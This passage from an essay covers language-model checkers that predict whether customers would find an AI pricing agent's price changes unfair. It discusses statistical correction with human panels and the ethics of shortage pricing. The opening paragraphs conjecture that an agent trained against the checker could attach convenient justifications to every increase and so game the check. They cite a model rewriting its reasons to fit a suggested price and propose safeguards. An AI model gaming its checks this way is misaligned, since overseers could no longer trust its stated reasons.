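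The reasons given for a price need particular care. In the 2020 survey, a promise to spend the profits on paid leave for workers made people far more tolerant of an increase. If the company trained its agent to pass the check, the agent could learn to attach a promise like that to every increase. This is a conjecture, and there seems to be no published example of it. But Claude Haiku 4.5 readily rewrote its reasons to support a price that someone had suggested, so a model can easily produce a convenient justification.

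The best protection is to keep the agent's words out of the vignette. The program should take costs from the accounts and mention a good cause only if the company has committed the money. The company should also avoid training the agent on the checker's scores. It could also run each vignette with and without the reason, in separate prompts. Arbel recommends separate sessions because a model that sees both versions together may adjust its answers to look consistent or to fit what the prompt seems to call for. If the predicted share falls from 60 to 20 per cent when the reason is included, a person should verify that the reason is true before anyone approves the price.

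Finally, the checker may make the same mistakes as the agent. Patel and colleagues review research in which different models' answers resembled one another more than different people's did, and suggest overlapping training text and similar training methods as causes. In the wine question, for example, the models almost always valued the old bottle at its current price. If the agent and the checker both value goods at their current price, the agent could raise the price of peanut butter already in stock and the checker would approve.

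Using a checker from another developer is therefore sensible but not enough. Two checkers that each miss 15 per cent of unfair changes would together miss about 2 per cent if their errors were unrelated, but 15 per cent if they always missed the same changes. The company can measure how much their errors overlap by testing both on vignettes that people have already judged, including plenty of cases like the peanut butter, but for new kinds of price changes it has to ask people.

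### Correcting the predictions with a human panel

Asking people about a few price changes can improve the estimate for many, using the correction that Horton and colleagues recommend. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) set out the statistics in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, building on older methods from survey sampling. Applied to a set of planned price changes, the method works like this:

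corrected average = model's average over many vignettes + average of (human share − model's prediction) over a few vignettes

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the checker predicts that an average of 30 per cent of customers would judge each of the 200 planned changes unfair. The company draws another 20 changes at random from the same simulation and asks 100 customers about each. On average, 36 per cent of customers judge these 20 changes unfair, but the checker predicts 28 per cent. The checker's average is 8 points too low, so the corrected average for the agent's price changes is 30 + 8 = 38 per cent.

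The margin of error depends on how consistent the checker's errors are:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(d² ÷ n + m² ÷ N)

Here n is the number of vignettes that people judged (20), N is the number that only the model judged (200), d is the standard deviation of the human-minus-model differences, and m is the standard deviation of the model's predictions. If d is 15 points and m is 18, the margin is about 7 points. If the human shares vary across vignettes with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 20 human results alone would have a margin of about 9. Adding the model's predictions reduces the margin as much as having people judge 31 vignettes instead of 20.

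These figures imply a correlation of about 0.69 between the human and predicted shares. That is slightly optimistic, since the digital twins' correlation with people across the 19 fees was about 0.64.

The correction assumes nothing about the model's quality, but it requires the human-judged vignettes to come from the same source as the rest and the predictions to be independent of the panel's answers. The estimate will be wrong if a manager picks 20 uncontroversial changes for the panel. It can also be wrong if the company adjusts its prompt until the checker agrees with the panel and then uses the same panel for the correction. The panel must also represent the customers because, as Wei and Zhu (2026) stress in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, the method does not correct for people who are missing from the survey.

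A poor checker can even make the estimate less precise. Suppose the company wants to know what proportion of the agent's changes are unfair, and uses the checker that flags 35 of 200. Its flag rate of 17.5 per cent is 7.5 points too high, and the correction removes that excess on average. But with so many false alarms, the differences between the checker's flags and people's judgments vary more than the judgments themselves. Asking people about 20 vignettes to correct the checker would give an estimate only as precise as asking them about 16 and ignoring the checker.

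The remedy is power tuning, which multiplies the predictions by a weight, usually between 0 and 1, chosen to make the result as precise as possible. At a weight of zero, the predictions have no effect. For the invented checker, the best weight is about 0.4, and the 20 vignettes would then give about as much precision as 29 would without the model. The real gain would be smaller because the company must estimate the weight from the same small panel.

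All of this improves the average over many price changes, which is useful for comparing two versions of an agent. But the check requires a decision on each change, and adding 8 points to every prediction would not make each one right. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) warn in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that applying one average correction to all questions gives biased results when the model's errors differ between questions. In the fee study, the average correction would have been about zero, so it would have left the twins' large errors on individual fees almost unchanged.

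Emmenegger and colleagues use other questions to learn a curve that converts the model's scores into likely human answers, then correct the result with a few human answers to the question being studied. They prove that this improves on power tuning only if the relationship between scores and answers is curved, because shifting or stretching the scores adds nothing in large samples. A price check therefore still needs some human answers to each vignette.

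Researchers have also tried the correction on single survey questions by comparing the model's predictions for individual people with those people's real answers. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used 100 human answers to each of three questions, about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. They simulated answers in four ways with four fairly small models. The uncorrected averages of the simulated answers were wrong by 35 to 86 per cent, depending on the method. The tuned correction reduced the error to 3–5 per cent.

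Almost all the improvement came from the human answers, however. The best weights for the model's predictions averaged only 0.05 to 0.3 across the three questions. The tuned version was as precise as averaging the 100 human answers plus 1 to 7 more, on average. The untuned version was less precise than leaving the model out, equivalent to averaging only 57 to 68 human answers. A correction calculated for everyone can also make estimates for one group less accurate. In the diet survey, it reduced the error for men from 13.9 to 8.7 per cent but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent.

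Wei and Zhu found similarly small gains in two large American surveys. Language models improved estimates of average opinions as much as adding 2.8 per cent more respondents would, and estimates of average health measures as much as adding 2.6 per cent. For conventional machine-learning programs trained on earlier waves of the surveys, the equivalent figures were 7.5 and 12.2 per cent. Language models have an advantage when there are no earlier answers to train on, and a company rarely has them for a new kind of price. GPT-5-mini predicted how people rate their own health about as well as a conventional program trained on roughly 1,000 people.

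These results suggest using the checker to choose which price changes to show people, then using their answers to decide what to do with those changes. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this "simulate-then-validate" in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, and contrast it with the riskier practice of confirming a model on some questions and then trusting it on others. In the example, showing each of the 35 flagged changes to 100 customers would cost about $200 in pay. The company should also show the panel a small random sample of the unflagged changes, because otherwise it won't learn what the checker misses.

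### Whether a company should obey the norm

Even if the check correctly predicts that 82 per cent of a store's customers would call the $20 shovel unfair, the store still has to decide whether to charge $20. Many economists would say that it should. As Buccafusco and colleagues summarise the argument, a higher price in a shortage directs goods to the people who will pay most for them, signals that the goods are scarce, and encourages suppliers to provide more. Elias and colleagues trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought that obstacles to price changes made famines worse, and cite George Stigler, who compared blaming prices for scarcity to blaming a thermometer for the heat.

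On this view, keeping the price at $15 may not be kind to customers. The first ones may buy two shovels each and leave none for someone who needs one to get to work. Elias and colleagues cite evidence from Cabral and Xu that sellers who worry about their reputations avoid raising prices when demand goes up, which can cause shortages even where no law limits prices. If many stores used a fairness check to block such increases, they could make these shortages more common.

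The argument is stronger when the shortage lasts longer. No new shovels will reach the store by the next morning, so a higher price mainly determines who gets the ones in stock. Over several weeks, a higher price could bring in more shovels. People seem open to this reasoning, since acceptance of an unregulated price rise doubled in the 2021 survey when the description mentioned such effects. A company could say that it expects new supplies if that is true.

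Critics reply that what people will pay is a poor measure of what they need. Someone with little money may need hand sanitizer badly and still lose it to a richer person who wants a spare bottle. Buccafusco and colleagues take this objection seriously but note that the alternatives also hurt some people. Selling to whoever comes first is hard on disabled people and on low-paid workers who can't take time off to shop, and a limit of one per customer is hard on large families.

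The philosopher Michael Sandel argues instead that people in a good society look after one another in a crisis, and that profiting from a neighbour's need damages this solidarity. His argument appeals to norms that a community actually shares, so evidence about public opinion is relevant to it. If most people stopped minding the $20 shovel, he would have less reason to condemn it, while the economists' argument would be unaffected.

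Even a manager who agrees with the economists may follow the norm to keep customers' trust. Elias and colleagues cite studies in which price changes antagonised customers and people gave up something of their own to report price gougers. In a hypothetical example, a store that sells 60 shovels at $20 instead of $15 makes an extra $300. If the increase drives away four customers who would each have brought in $100 of profit over the next year, the store loses $100 overall. The check only predicts how many people will disapprove, so the manager has to estimate how many will leave from the store's own sales.

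A price can be unfair even if most people approve of it. A practice will pass a check based on predicted opinion if most people regard it as normal, even if it treats a minority badly. For example, if the public sees nothing wrong with paying a freelancer in the Philippines half as much as an American for the same work, an agent that does this will pass. A company therefore needs separate tests for discrimination.

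Preserving trust also gives a company no reason to hold back when its customers have nowhere else to go. An agent that maximises profit will look for these customers, such as the tenant in the 1986 vignette who was unlikely to move. The check can flag the price increases the agent plans for them, but the company would lose little by going ahead, so the reason for rejecting those increases has to be that they are unfair.
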